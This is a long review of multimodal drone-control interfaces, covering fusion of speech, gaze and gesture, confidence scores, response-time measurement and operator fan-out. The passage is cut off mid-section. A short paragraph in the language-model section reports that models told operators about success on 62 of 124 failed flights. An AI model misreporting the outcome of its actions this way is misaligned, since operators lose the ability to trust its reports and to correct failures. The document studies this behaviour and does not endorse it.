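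Lim, Khor and Ling (2025), in *Taking Flight with Dialogue*, tested four families of language models on local hardware. Three of them generated valid flight commands every time, meaning commands in the correct format that the drone could execute. Such commands may still be wrong for the task, and the best combination of language and vision models completed only 40% of its missions.

#### Predictability

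An engineer can list every command a word tree will accept but can't do the same for a language model, whose mistakes are harder to anticipate. Choutri and colleagues had three model families write code for a small indoor drone and found unsafe code in 3% of cases for GPT, 8% for Gemini and 15% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's code sometimes called functions that didn't exist. The test used only a few types of command and model versions from autumn 2025, so the ranking is of little use now, but the errors still show the kinds of mistakes language models can make.

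They address this by putting fixed rules between the model and the drone. The drone must stay between 0.1 and 2.5 metres above the ground, climb or descend no faster than 0.5 metres per second, and have at least 20% of its battery left. If a command breaks a limit, the software gives a warning or rewrites the command into one that is allowed. Rewriting keeps the drone safe, but the drone may then do something the operator didn't ask for. An operator who orders a climb to three metres would want to know that the drone will stop lower.

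*Taking Flight with Dialogue* and the work of Choutri and colleagues mostly concern how a command reaches the drone, but problems can also arise afterwards, when the model manages the flight. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), language models had to hold for about ten seconds, and only 26 of 110 attempts came within two seconds of that. A model has no clock of its own and can let time pass only by calling another function, so the paper assigns anything with a deadline to ordinary code.

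The models also reported success to the operator on 62 of the 124 flights that failed. An operator who speaks to a drone through a language model, and hears the result from the same model, could therefore believe that an order had been carried out when it had not. Confirmation needs to come from the drone's own flight data.

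## How are the separate signals combined into one command?

Combining speech with pointing is an old idea. *Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) describes a room at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where a user sat facing a wall-sized screen, speaking into a microphone and wearing a magnetic position sensor on one wrist. The screen showed simple coloured shapes, sometimes over a map. When the user said "put that there" while pointing first at a shape and then at an empty spot, the computer moved the shape there.

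The software needed both signals, because the verb "put" gave the action and the hand gave the positions of the object and its destination. Bolt's software treated the verb as a routine with blanks and waited until speech or pointing had filled each one. Users could point to a shape without knowing its name. Pointing would also help a drone operator who wants a closer look at an unfamiliar vehicle in the video. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the project, and Bolt suggested moving battalion formations around a terrain map as one possible use.

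The speech recogniser held up to 120 words and accepted at most five in a sentence. In *Put-that-there*, a further account of the project, Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen assumed that speech recognition would never be 100% accurate, so they used redundant channels and had the computer ask the user about ambiguous input. Today's recognisers are far better, but the reasoning still applies. Ameri and colleagues, whose voice system often failed to identify the right drone, suggest adding gestures or visual context to resolve such cases.

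### Four designs

A drone interface can have several input channels without ever combining them, so calling it "multimodal" explains little about how it produces a command. The table shows how four designs handle the same order, "send drone 2 north."

| Design | What the operator might do | What happens if one channel fails |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Gives the whole order by speech, or the whole order by gesture | The operator changes to another channel |
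| Complementary | Says "send that one north" while looking at drone 2 | The command is incomplete |
| Redundant | Says "drone two, go north" and also signals it by hand | It depends on whether the software needs both signals |
| Weighted fusion | Speaks, looks and points, each more or less clearly | The other channels may outweigh the faulty one |

Working systems often mix these designs. *Co-speech gestures for human-robot collaboration* (2023) describes a robot that a person can stop with either speech or a gesture. The person has to both speak and point to have it pick up a particular part.

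#### Switching between channels

Switching between channels is the easiest design to build because each command comes entirely from one channel. The prototype in *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* accepts speech, gestures and on-screen buttons interchangeably. All three select from the same short list of movements, such as going left by up to one metre, so the flight software works the same way whichever channel the operator uses. A quadrotor system from 2019 switched between an eye tracker, a Kinect depth camera and speech software.

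The operator can then choose a channel to suit the conditions, such as speech in the dark or gestures next to a loud engine. But each command is still only as accurate as the channel used, so a spoken command has the speech recogniser's error rate.

The channels also have to agree on directions. In the prototype, the drone turns to face the operator, and "right" always means the operator's right, so the drone moves to its own left. Once the drone turns away from the operator, its left no longer matches the operator's right. The prototype therefore recognises gestures for turning but doesn't yet act on them. Its tests so far used a simple simulated drone.

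*Multimodal Control of UAV Based on Gesture, Eye Movement and Voice Interaction* (Zhou, Han and Meng, 2023) also used gaze, gesture and speech. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* groups it with earlier systems that were little used in complex settings and did not rigorously address safety limits during flight.

#### Channels that fill different parts of a command

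Put-that-there is a complementary design, and people seem to like working this way. *Augmenting speech transcripts of VR recordings with gaze, pointing, and visual context* (2025) cites research in which people preferred to point at a complicated object rather than describe it, even if they had to move to point at it.

Chandarana, Meszaros and colleagues, in *Natural Language Based Multimodal Interface for UAV Mission Planning*, applied the idea to planning drone flights. The operator traced a shape in the air above a hand-tracking sensor, such as a straight line or a spiral, and spoke its measurements, such as "10 meters". This division is sensible because shapes like spirals are easier to draw and distances are easier to say.

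After less than an hour of training, twelve researchers each built three flight paths of three segments. The average time per path ranged from 57 to 69 seconds, depending on its shape. The software misrecognized gestures more often than speech, while participants made more mistakes when speaking than when gesturing. The study suggests that people can learn the interface quickly, but because nobody did the same task with a mouse, or with speech or gestures alone, it can't show whether combining the two made planning faster or more accurate.

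The software paired the inputs in order, matching the first shape with the first set of measurements, the second with the second, and so on. This works when one channel is merely slower than the other. But if the software missed the first distance, it would attach the second distance to the first shape, and every later pair would be wrong too. Extra segments, another common error, could cause the same problem. The operator saw the finished path on the screen but couldn't edit it.

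Designers can reduce such mix-ups by deciding in advance which channel may supply which part of a command. *Multi-Modal Data Fusion in Enhancing Human-Machine Interaction for Robotic Applications* (2022) describes a robot with a "multimodal grammar" that sets these rules for commands such as "go there", which needs a pair of coordinates. Such a grammar lets the software detect which part is missing and wait for it.

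Complementary channels can also steer drones continuously. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026), sensors on the head, hands and chest together produce five numbers for a simulated swarm of 15 drones: three speeds, a turning rate and the spacing between drones. An ordinary controller with two sticks has only four axes, so it would need an extra control for the spacing.

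#### Channels that check each other

Redundant channels carry the same information, so the designer has to decide what the system should do when only one of them detects a command. Suppose each of two channels misses 5% of real commands and falsely detects a command 1% of the time when the operator gives none, and their errors are independent. If either channel can trigger a command, the system misses only 0.25% of commands, but its false activations rise to about 2%. If both channels must agree, false activations fall to 0.01%, but the system misses almost 10% of commands.

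The first rule suits a "stop" command, because missing one is usually worse than stopping for no reason. The second suits the release of a weapon. Other rules fall in between. *Multimodal Uncertainty Reduction for Intention Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (Trick, Koert and colleagues, 2019) mentions a bathing robot that accepts the speech recogniser's first choice only if it is also one of the gesture recogniser's top two.

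### Matching signals in time

The signals that make up one order rarely arrive together. In Bolt's system, the word "there" marked when the computer read the pointing position, so the user could say "create a blue square", take time to aim, and then say "there". The software had to know when the word was spoken, because the recogniser did not produce its result until about 0.3 seconds after the sentence ended.

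Timing is a bigger problem for gaze, because the eyes move on quickly. Suppose an operator looks at a drone, says "send that one north", and glances at the area to the north before finishing the sentence. A speech system waits for a silence at the end of the sentence, and that silence can last longer than a fixation. If the software checks the gaze only after the silence, the operator will probably be looking at something else. It should instead keep a short recording of the gaze and look up where the operator was looking when they said "that one".

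A hand signal can also come too late. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a method called GazeHandSync for interfaces in which the user looks at an item and pinches two fingers to select it. If the user has looked away by the time the pinch arrives, the method links the pinch to the earlier fixation on the item.

Another solution is to collect signals over a fixed period. In *Safe Multimodal Communication in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), the robot's software captures a pointing gesture about 15 times per second but can't process a sentence until the speaker has finished it. The software opens a time window when the first signal arrives and merges what it receives before the window closes. A neural network then turns the result into a command or reports that information is missing.

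The designers chose the length of this window arbitrarily. A short window could close before a slow speaker finishes, while a long one could combine a sentence with a gesture from the previous order. The right length probably depends on the operator and on how quickly orders come, so a setting that works in a quiet test may be wrong for a busy mission.

### Confidence scores

The software also needs an estimate of how reliable each signal is, so many recognisers attach a confidence score to their result, usually between 0 and 1. They calculate it in different ways. The gesture system in *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the share of its last five predictions that match the most common one. If four of the five are "left", the score is 0.8. In the system of Ameri and colleagues, the language model produces the score itself and subtracts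 at least 0.1 if it had to correct a likely mishearing, such as "drone too".

A score of 0.8 from one of these systems doesn't mean the same as a score of 0.8 from the other. Five matching predictions show that a gesture recogniser is consistent, but they could all be wrong. A system's scores are well calibrated if, for example, results with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Without calibration, an overconfident channel will have too much influence on the combined result.

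Calibration depends on realistic test data, because the choice of test can greatly change the apparent accuracy. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) reports scores of 0.997, 0.910 and 0.783 for the same gesture classifier under three test protocols. A designer who saw only the first score would trust gestures far too much.

Ameri and colleagues apply two thresholds to the final score. The system carries out the command if the score is above the upper threshold, asks the operator to confirm it if the score is between the two, and asks the operator to repeat it if the score is below the lower one. Even when the score is high, more than one drone may fit the description. The system then has to determine which one the operator meant, for example by highlighting the candidates on the screen.

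### Early and late fusion

In early fusion, the software merges the measurements before interpreting them. For example, a single classifier might choose the command from eye and hand positions together. In late fusion, the software interprets each channel separately and then combines the results.

*Learning Multimodal Confidence for Intention Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off between early and late fusion. Early fusion suits continuous, synchronised signals, such as hand and body positions. It usually needs a lot of training data, and engineers have to retrain the whole model if they add or replace a channel. Late fusion depends less on exact timing, and engineers can replace the speech recogniser without changing the others.

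Late fusion loses detail. Once the gaze channel has output "drone A, 55%", the rest of the system can't distinguish an operator who stared at a point between two drones from one who looked back and forth between them. Early fusion could use that difference if the training data contained enough examples of both.

Language models make the distinction less clear. *Unmanned aerial vehicle control method based on natural language and eye movement*, a Chinese patent application published in 2026, describes a system that sets a drone's target position from speech and gaze. A language model turns the speech into an instruction, while a separate encoder reduces the eye movements to a series of features. The system therefore interprets the speech before fusion but leaves the gaze data fairly raw. The application is evidence that developers are pursuing this combination, but patent applicants don't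 have to show that their invention works well.

### Working through an ambiguous order

Zhao and colleagues use a common formula for weighted late fusion. For each candidate command *c*, the software takes the probability *Pᵢ(c)* from each of the *K* channels, raises it to that channel's weight *wᵢ*, and multiplies the results:

*P(c) = (1/Z) × P₁(c)^w₁ × P₂(c)^w₂ × … × P_K(c)^w_K*

*Z* is the sum of these products over all the candidates, so dividing by it makes the final probabilities add up to 1. A channel with a weight of 0 has no influence, and a channel's influence grows with its weight.

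Suppose an operator says "send that one north" while looking between two drones, A and B, on a screen. The speech recogniser identifies the action with certainty, but "that one" could mean either drone, so each has a probability of 0.5 based on speech alone.

The icons are 2.2 cm apart, and the eye tracker places the gaze on the line between them, 1.0 cm from A and 1.2 cm from B. If the tracker's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.1 cm, or about 1 degree at a normal desk distance, A is *e^((1.2² − 1.0²) / (2 × 1.1²))* ≈ 1.2 times as likely as B. This gives probabilities of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B.

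The operator also makes a vague hand movement, mostly towards B. The motion sensor gives A 0.30 and B 0.70. Suppose that earlier use has shown the hand to be more reliable than gaze when icons are this close, so the weights are 1 for speech, 0.5 for gaze and 1.5 for the hand. The products are:

- **Drone A:** 0.5 × 0.55^0.5 × 0.30^1.5 ≈ 0.061
- **Drone B:** 0.5 × 0.45^0.5 × 0.70^1.5 ≈ 0.196

The probability of B is 0.196 / (0.061 + 0.196) ≈ 0.76. The next table shows how the answer changes as the software uses more of the evidence.

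| Evidence | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Speech and gaze, equal weights | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Speech, gaze and hand, equal weights | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Speech, gaze and hand, chosen weights | 0.24 | 0.76 |

If the system acts only above 0.9 and asks for confirmation between 0.6 and 0.9, it should highlight drone B and wait for the operator to confirm. With speech and gaze alone, it should ask the operator to name the drone rather than send A north just because A is slightly ahead.

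#### Where the weights come from

Weights can also make the system more confident than the evidence justifies. If the designer gave gaze a weight of 10 and ignored the hand, the system would rate A 88% likely from the same glance, although the tracker can barely distinguish the two drones. Zhao and colleagues therefore learn the weights from about 32 to 64 interactions in which the user also gives the correct answer. They require the weights to add up to the number of channels, which stops the system from raising all of them at once.

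They also distinguish two reasons for doubting a channel. A recogniser may misidentify a word, or it may identify the word correctly but still lack the information to choose between possible meanings. In the drone example, speech has the second problem. A better microphone would not help determine which drone "that one" refers to.

#### Why multiply?

A simpler method is to average the probabilities. In the example, averaging the three channels gives B only 0.55. Averaging also can't make the system more certain when channels agree. If two channels each give a drone 0.7, the average is still 0.7, while multiplication with equal weights gives 0.84. Trick and colleagues chose multiplication for this reason. When channels disagree, multiplication leaves the system less certain and gives the more confident channel more influence.

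The increase to 0.84 is justified only if the channels make their errors independently. If both figures come from the same glance, the second adds no new evidence and the correct probability is still 0.7.

Multiplication also means that any one channel can rule out a candidate. If the hand sensor lost sight of the hand and assigned drone B a probability of 0, the product for B would be 0 whatever the operator said. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by requiring every probability to be above zero. A sensor with no useful reading should give all the candidates the same probability, which leaves the result unchanged.

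### How much fusion has helped

Trick and colleagues tested equal-weight multiplication on a kitchen robot that had to recognise nine requests. Speech alone was right 63% of the time, gesture 86%, gaze 59%, and the arrangement of objects on the table 79%. Combining all four raised accuracy to 94%. Two fairly weak channels could still be useful, but accuracy was slightly higher without speech. All 90 test examples came from one person, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works across different people.

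Baek, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Interpretable Multimodal Gesture Recognition for Drone and Mobile Robot Teleoperation*. They recorded 20 gestures, based on the signals ground crews give to aircraft, with smartwatches on both wrists and gloves that sense the fingers. For each sensor and gesture, they calculated the log-odds, *ln(p / (1 − p))*, where *p* is the probability of that gesture, and added these values across the sensors. In a choice between two commands, this is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities with equal weights. An engineer can inspect the individual values to see which sensor most influenced a decision.

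They trained the system on some participants and tested it on a new person. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, was 93.6% with all the sensors, 93.8% without the finger sensors, and 8% with only the finger sensors. Most of the gestures were large arm movements, so the finger sensors added little. The data came from six people indoors, and the researchers removed periods without a valid gesture, which makes the task easier than real use.

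#### Voice and gesture in a simulator

*Multimodal Fusion of Voice and Gesture Data for UAV Control* (Xiang, Tan and colleagues, *Drones*, 2022) provides the most direct evidence for drones. A hand-tracking sensor and a microphone could each supply the object of a command, the action and its size. The system adjusted how much weight it gave each channel as it ran. Accuracy was 77.0% with gesture alone, 83.8% with voice alone and 95.9% with both.

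If the two channels had made independent errors, both would have been wrong about 3.7% of the time (0.230 × 0.162), and at least one would have been right 96.3% of the time. The combined system came very close to that, so it must have picked the right channel almost every time they disagreed, or worked out some commands that both had misread. This is a large gain, but it depends on the channels rarely failing together, which is easier to achieve in a simulator than in a noisy, shaking vehicle.

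Ten volunteers also used the system to explore a simulated city. They gave 811 directional commands, with 18 faults (2.2%). No volunteer had more than three faults, and one had none. The overall rate mostly reflects a few common commands, since 325 were "forward" and only three were "backward". No flights used voice alone or gesture alone for comparison.

The volunteers liked the system. Every item on their questionnaire had an average score between 6.7 and 7, and the most common answer to each was 7. But in the second round of peer review, one reviewer asked how long the system took to respond and how its error rate compared with a joystick's. The gain over voice or gesture alone doesn't show how the system compares with a joystick, which may be more accurate than all three.

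#### Gaze and head movement

*Enhancing UAV Human-Machine Interaction With Multimodal Behavioral Data* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes GPIUAV, a system that combines gaze with head position. In real-world drone tasks, it had an average control accuracy of 92.5% and a mean response time of 1.106 seconds.

Gaze and head position depend on each other more closely than voice and gesture do. A head-mounted eye tracker measures where the eyes point relative to the head, so the software also needs the head's direction to work out what the operator is looking at. If the head is turned 20 degrees to the right and the eyes another 10, the operator is looking 30 degrees to the right. An error in either angle shifts the result, and neither measurement can fully replace the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that future systems could compare the two signals to detect faults.

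They also compare GPIUAV with manual operation. They conclude from its consistent task completion that it depends less on the operator's skill and makes control more stable. This could be valuable for a force with many inexperienced operators, but a consistent system isn't necessarily fast or accurate. A system that always takes 1.1 seconds is consistent even if a skilled pilot with a joystick would need half as long. The 92.5% and 1.106 seconds describe only GPIUAV's performance, so they can't show that it is faster or more accurate than manual control.

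## How are response time and mission performance measured?

A response time such as GPIUAV's 1.106 seconds is useful only if we know what started the clock and what stopped it. The clock might start when a warning appears or when the operator finishes speaking, and it might stop when the software recognises the command or when the drone begins to turn. Mission performance also needs a clear definition, because a system can recognise nearly every word and still send the drone to the wrong place.

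### Timing one order

An order passes through seven stages. The operator notices an event, decides what to do and expresses a command. The software recognises the command and the operator confirms it. The data link then carries it to the drone, and the drone responds.

Suppose a warning shows that drone 2 is approaching a restricted area, and the operator wants it to stop and hold position. The times below are hypothetical.

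| Stage | Voice (seconds) | Touch (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the warning | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Deciding | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Expressing the command | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Recognition | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Confirmation | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Data link | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drone begins to slow down | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **11.0** | **10.1** |

Speaking an order is quicker than reaching for a tablet, selecting the drone and opening a menu, but confirming it by voice takes longer. After the operator pauses at the end of the sentence, the voice system reads the order back and waits for the operator to say "confirm". On the tablet, the operator only has to press a second button.

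Which interface is faster depends on the part of the sequence that a researcher chooses to report:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Voice (seconds) | Touch (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning appears | Operator finishes the command | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| Warning appears | Software recognises the command | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| Operator finishes the command | Software recognises the command | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Warning appears | Drone begins to slow down | 11.0 | 10.1 |

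Without the spoken confirmation, voice would be faster in the full comparison, at 8.5 seconds. But the system would no longer have a check on misheard orders, so a fair comparison needs similar protection for both methods.

In a NASA simulator experiment, drone pilots responded fastest with an autopilot panel but finished the task fastest with a stick and throttle. *NASA's UAS Integration into the NAS*, by Fern, Rorie and Shively, compares three kinds of controls for carrying out air traffic control instructions. Pilots began to respond after 1 second with the panel, 4 seconds with the stick and throttle, and 6 seconds when they had to edit waypoints. Entering the change then took 9 seconds with the panel, 1 second with the stick and 33 seconds with waypoints. The whole task took 27 seconds with the stick, 31 with the panel and 54 with waypoints. The paper reports that the stick and the panel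 were significantly faster than waypoints, meaning that chance alone is an unlikely explanation. It does not report a significant difference between the stick and the panel.

Some timing schemes leave out part of the response. In *Air Traffic Controller Performance and Acceptability of Multiple UAS*, Vu, Strybel and colleagues list four components of a drone's response to a controller. The first two both start when the controller's instruction ends. One lasts until the pilot's spoken reply, and the other until the pilot's first control input. The third runs from when the pilot finishes entering the command to the start of the manoeuvre, and the fourth from then until the manoeuvre shows on the controller's radar. The time the pilot spends entering the command falls between the second and third components, and this was the slowest step when pilots used waypoints.

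Pilots also correct their own commands, so in *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Fern, Rorie and colleagues recorded both the first and the final command that pilots sent after a collision warning. If a pilot sends a heading of 110 degrees and then changes it to 120, timing only the first command leaves out the time taken to correct it. A summary could report any of several averages from this study as "the response time". Pilots began entering a manoeuvre 19 seconds after the warning and told air traffic control after 29 seconds. They sent the final command after 34 or 42 seconds, depending on how much help the display gave.

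*Performance Index Based on Predicted Auditory Reaction Time Analysis* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes an index that uses an eye tracker to measure how quickly a drone pilot finds the information needed to carry out a spoken command. The measurement ends before the pilot touches anything. The index is a reasonable way to compare display layouts, and a neural network is meant to extend it to commands that the researchers have not timed. To test the network, they left two of their 14 timed commands out of its training. Its predictions for those two differed from the pilot's average measured times by 5.5% and 15.9%.

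The paper defines reaction time in two ways, measuring it either from the end of the spoken command or from the moment the pilot first looks at a relevant part of the display. If a pilot needs 1.5 seconds to find the first relevant item and another second to find the rest, the reaction time is 2.5 seconds under the first definition and 1 second under the second.

### From recognised commands to successful missions

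Researchers use several measures of success, and their definitions vary. The following are typical.

| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition accuracy | Commands the software identified correctly, divided by commands given | Actions that nobody ordered |
| Command error rate | Commands that led to a wrong action or none, divided by commands given | How serious each error was |
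| Completion rate | Missions that reached their planned end, divided by missions started | Whether the result was any use |
| Success rate | Missions that achieved their goal within stated limits, divided by missions started | How much effort the operator needed |

A drone that flies its whole search pattern over the wrong village and returns safely has completed its mission without succeeding.

Even a low rate of recognition errors adds up over a mission. If a mission takes 20 commands and the software identifies each one correctly 98% of the time, the chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, assuming independent errors. An operator who notices an error can repeat the command, so an error doesn't always make the mission fail. The consequences also depend on the command, since a wrong "left" while steering may only cause a one-second delay, while a wrong altitude could destroy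 the aircraft.

Accuracy also depends on which commands the researchers include. Henry and colleagues tested a direct speech system that was right 93% of the time on simple commands but 82% of the time on their full set of spontaneous speech. The second figure better indicates how well the system would work with an untrained speaker.

Even with perfect recognition, the operator may choose the wrong order or give the right one too late, or the drone may be unable to carry it out. Lim and colleagues found that language models can produce valid flight commands every time and still fail most of their missions.

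### Workload and situation awareness

An operator may succeed only by working at the limit of their ability, with no capacity left to handle an emergency. Researchers usually measure this workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, normally on scales from 0 to 100. In the full version, the operator also compares the factors in pairs to show which contributed most to the workload, and these choices set the weights used to average the ratings into an overall score. Voice control could reduce physical demand but increase frustration, leaving the overall score about the same, so researchers should publish the six ratings as well.

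Some researchers infer workload from how quickly people do a routine task. Vu and colleagues used both this method and NASA-TLX workload ratings with eight air traffic controllers, who had one, two or four drones among the aircraft in their sector. The controllers accepted new aircraft faster when there were more drones, which suggests that their workload fell. But their NASA-TLX ratings were lowest with two drones, at 49, compared with 56 for one and 55 for four.

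The researchers kept the total number of aircraft roughly constant, so more drones meant fewer conventional aircraft to accept, which explains the result on the timed measure. The difference in ratings may be noise. The paper gives a p-value of 0.025, which would mean a 2.5% chance of differences at least this large if the number of drones had no effect. But the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10.

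Situation awareness needs a different kind of test, because an operator can feel calm and well informed while missing a problem. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers pause the simulator, hide the screens and ask the operator what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used SAGAT with pilots who supervised drones inspecting buildings. One question was which buildings had drones working on them. The score was the number of buildings the pilot named correctly, divided by the number of buildings in the pilot's answer, the correct answer, or both. If drones were working on buildings A, B and C and the pilot named B, C and D, the score was 2/4, or 0.5.

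Pausing makes the answers easy to score, but it interrupts the task and may teach operators what to watch for. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness* avoids the pause by asking pilots during the flight where their drones are and timing how long they take to look at the right place. A fast response shows that the pilot knew where to look, but not that they understood what the drone was doing.

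### How many drones can one person handle?

Fan-out estimates how many drones one operator can handle at once. The standard formula is

*FO = NT / IT + 1*

where *NT* is neglect time, how long a drone performs acceptably without attention, and *IT* is interaction time, how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a drone can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7. The operator can attend to six other drones before the first needs help again.

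This assumes that drones ask for help one at a time and that the operator always responds immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the average waiting time, *WT*:

*FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1*

With an average wait of 20 seconds, the fan-out in the example falls from 7 to 4.

Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones waited for their operator in a simulated attack on air defences, in which 12 people each supervised four drones. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that they needed help. Including these waits lowered estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the design of the decision aid. The drop was smallest with software that armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed it within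 30 seconds. Only three people used each design, so their ranking is uncertain. Still, operators could plausibly miss problems for long periods in any system that mostly runs itself.

Switching between drones also takes time, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. Cummings and Mitchell could see which drone the operator had selected but not when the operator had understood its situation, so their interaction time includes this switching time and can't be separated from it.

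In their 2004 paper *Fan-out*, which proposed an earlier version of the formula, Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing a robot, recalling its situation, solving its problem and expressing the command. They found that expressing the command was a minor part of the total when people controlled several robots. This limits how much a faster input method can help. If the operator in the example spends 4 of the 20 seconds expressing the command and speech halves that, fan-out rises only from 7 to about 7.7.

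An operator's trust in the robots also affects how many they can handle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. An operator who checks a drone every minute gains little from its ability to fly alone for two minutes. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle.

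Xu and colleagues compared a fan-out estimate with actual performance. They used Olsen and Wood's version, which divides the average time between the times when a drone needs attention by the interaction time. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.8 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. Six experienced pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
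|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Output per drone fell mainly after 10 drones, which fits the estimate. But there were only 532 points to inspect, so the largest fleet may have been running out of them. Operators' awareness of the drones' status had already dropped sharply at 10. Based on these results, a commander might choose 15 drones if coverage matters most, or 5 if the operator needs to catch every fault.

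A person who handles a much larger number of robots is usually supervising them as a group. According to *GURU* (2026), one person supervised 100 robots in field studies for a DARPA swarm programme, but the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should compare a new interface with the best conventional controls that operators already use, with the same automation for both so that only the input method differs. Participants need enough practice with each interface and should resemble the intended users, since results from novices may not hold for trained pilots.

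People improve during an experiment and then get tired, so researchers should vary the order of the conditions, a method called counterbalancing. In the study by Xu and colleagues, each fleet size came first for two pilots, second for two and third for two.

The collision-warning experiment by Fern and colleagues is a good model in several respects. The participants were 12 active-duty pilots of the RQ-4, a large US surveillance drone. They practised before using each of four displays, and the researchers counterbalanced the order. While watching for other aircraft, the pilots also answered chat messages and worked through checklists for simulated malfunctions. Without such secondary tasks, response times can be unrealistically short. Vu and colleagues make this point about an earlier study in which drone pilots who had no other tasks replied to controllers after an average of 2.5 seconds.

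Fern and colleagues designed their experiment well, but the times they report are inconsistent. They write that the more informative displays saved 13.79 seconds, while the averages they give, 33.98 and 41.77 seconds, differ by only 7.79 seconds.

Averages also hide the slowest responses, which may be the ones that matter in combat. Suppose the voice system in the first example mishears one order in ten, and each repetition adds 6 seconds. The average rises only from 11 to about 11.7 seconds, but one order in ten takes 17 seconds or more. Researchers should publish the spread of response times and count the trials that failed or ran out of time.

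When comparing two displays, Yu and colleagues removed reaction times above 5 seconds, which they attributed mainly to eye-tracker error. Some of these delays may instead have occurred because the pilot couldn't find the information, which is what the index should detect. All their data came from one expert pilot.

### A voice-control study with conflicting results

In *Evaluation of Human Performance in the Operation of a UAV*, a paper for the European Safety and Reliability Conference (ESREL), Sarmento, Rehder and colleagues (2023) asked whether one person could both fly a military drone and operate its camera. In a simulated mission, volunteers supported Brazilian soldiers searching for a kidnapped official along a river in the Amazon. The volunteers had to find and identify people in villages before the soldiers arrived.

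The experiment had three conditions. In two, the volunteer both flew the drone and operated the camera, navigating with manual controls in one and by voice in the other. In the third, the volunteer operated only the camera while a member of the research team flew the drone. "Manual" meant entering waypoints and autopilot settings, because the researchers had disabled direct steering for the mission.

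Each of the 24 volunteers flew twice, using two of the three settings. The researchers recorded heart rate and heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats. Higher workload tends to raise heart rate and lower its variability. The volunteers also rated their workload from 1 to 5 during the flight.

In the first flight, the settings ranked differently by heart rate than by heart-rate variability. In the second, both measures suggested that workload was lowest with voice and highest when one person did everything manually. Sarmento and colleagues reasonably suspect that the volunteers were still learning during the first flight, but this means the clearer result comes from only half the data. Different people flew each setting in the second flight, about eight per setting if the settings were evenly distributed. Speaking also changes breathing, which affects heart-rate variability,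 so that measure may partly reflect talking.

The volunteers' own ratings showed no effect of the setting (p = 0.993). One sentence in the paper says the setting influenced the ratings, which contradicts the table it introduces. The sentence is probably a copying error, because the same wording appears in the paragraph on heart rate. The paper's conclusion calls the ratings inconclusive.

*A human-machine interface analysis*, by Rehder, Sarmento and colleagues, reports nearly the opposite result for voice control, which produced the worst performance and the highest self-reported workload. The paper describes the same three settings and also had 24 operators, so it may draw on the same flights. The operators had to give their commands in English, and the researchers suggest language barriers and poor optimisation of the voice system as possible reasons for the result. The two papers don't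 show whether a well-designed system in the operators' own language would reduce workload. In a better test, every volunteer would fly all three settings after longer training, and the researchers would name their main measure in advance.

These kinds of measures can agree when the difference between interfaces is large. In the 2017 dissertation *Effect of Interface Design on Cognitive Workload in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Zhang assigned 48 people to a standard drone interface, an improved one or a deliberately worsened one. The improved version caused the least workload according to several measures. Blink duration also differed between the interfaces, and it correlated with how well people answered questions about the state of the system. Voice and manual control may differ much less than the improved and worsened interfaces did, so detecting the difference would probably take more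 people or more flights.

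## Do multimodal interfaces make drone operators faster or more successful?

They can, depending on the task and on what the operator would otherwise use. Voice has helped people whose hands were busy, and body movement has helped people adjust several things at once. Operators who already had a touchscreen or mouse gained little or no speed when researchers added voice.

The results for GPIUAV, for Xiang and colleagues' voice-and-gesture system, and from the conflicting Brazilian experiments with voice control don't establish whether multimodal interfaces make drone operators faster or more successful. Better comparisons exist, but most are small and took place in simulators.

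### Touch and voice in a helicopter

The US Army wants its helicopter crews to work with drones. Under one proposal, the officer who commands a group of Black Hawks would also control several drones that scout the route and the landing zone. *Effects of Touch, Voice, and Multimodal Input on Multiple-UAV Monitoring* (Levulis, Kim and DeLucia, 2016) tested three interfaces for this job in a simulator: a touchscreen, voice commands, and one that accepted both.

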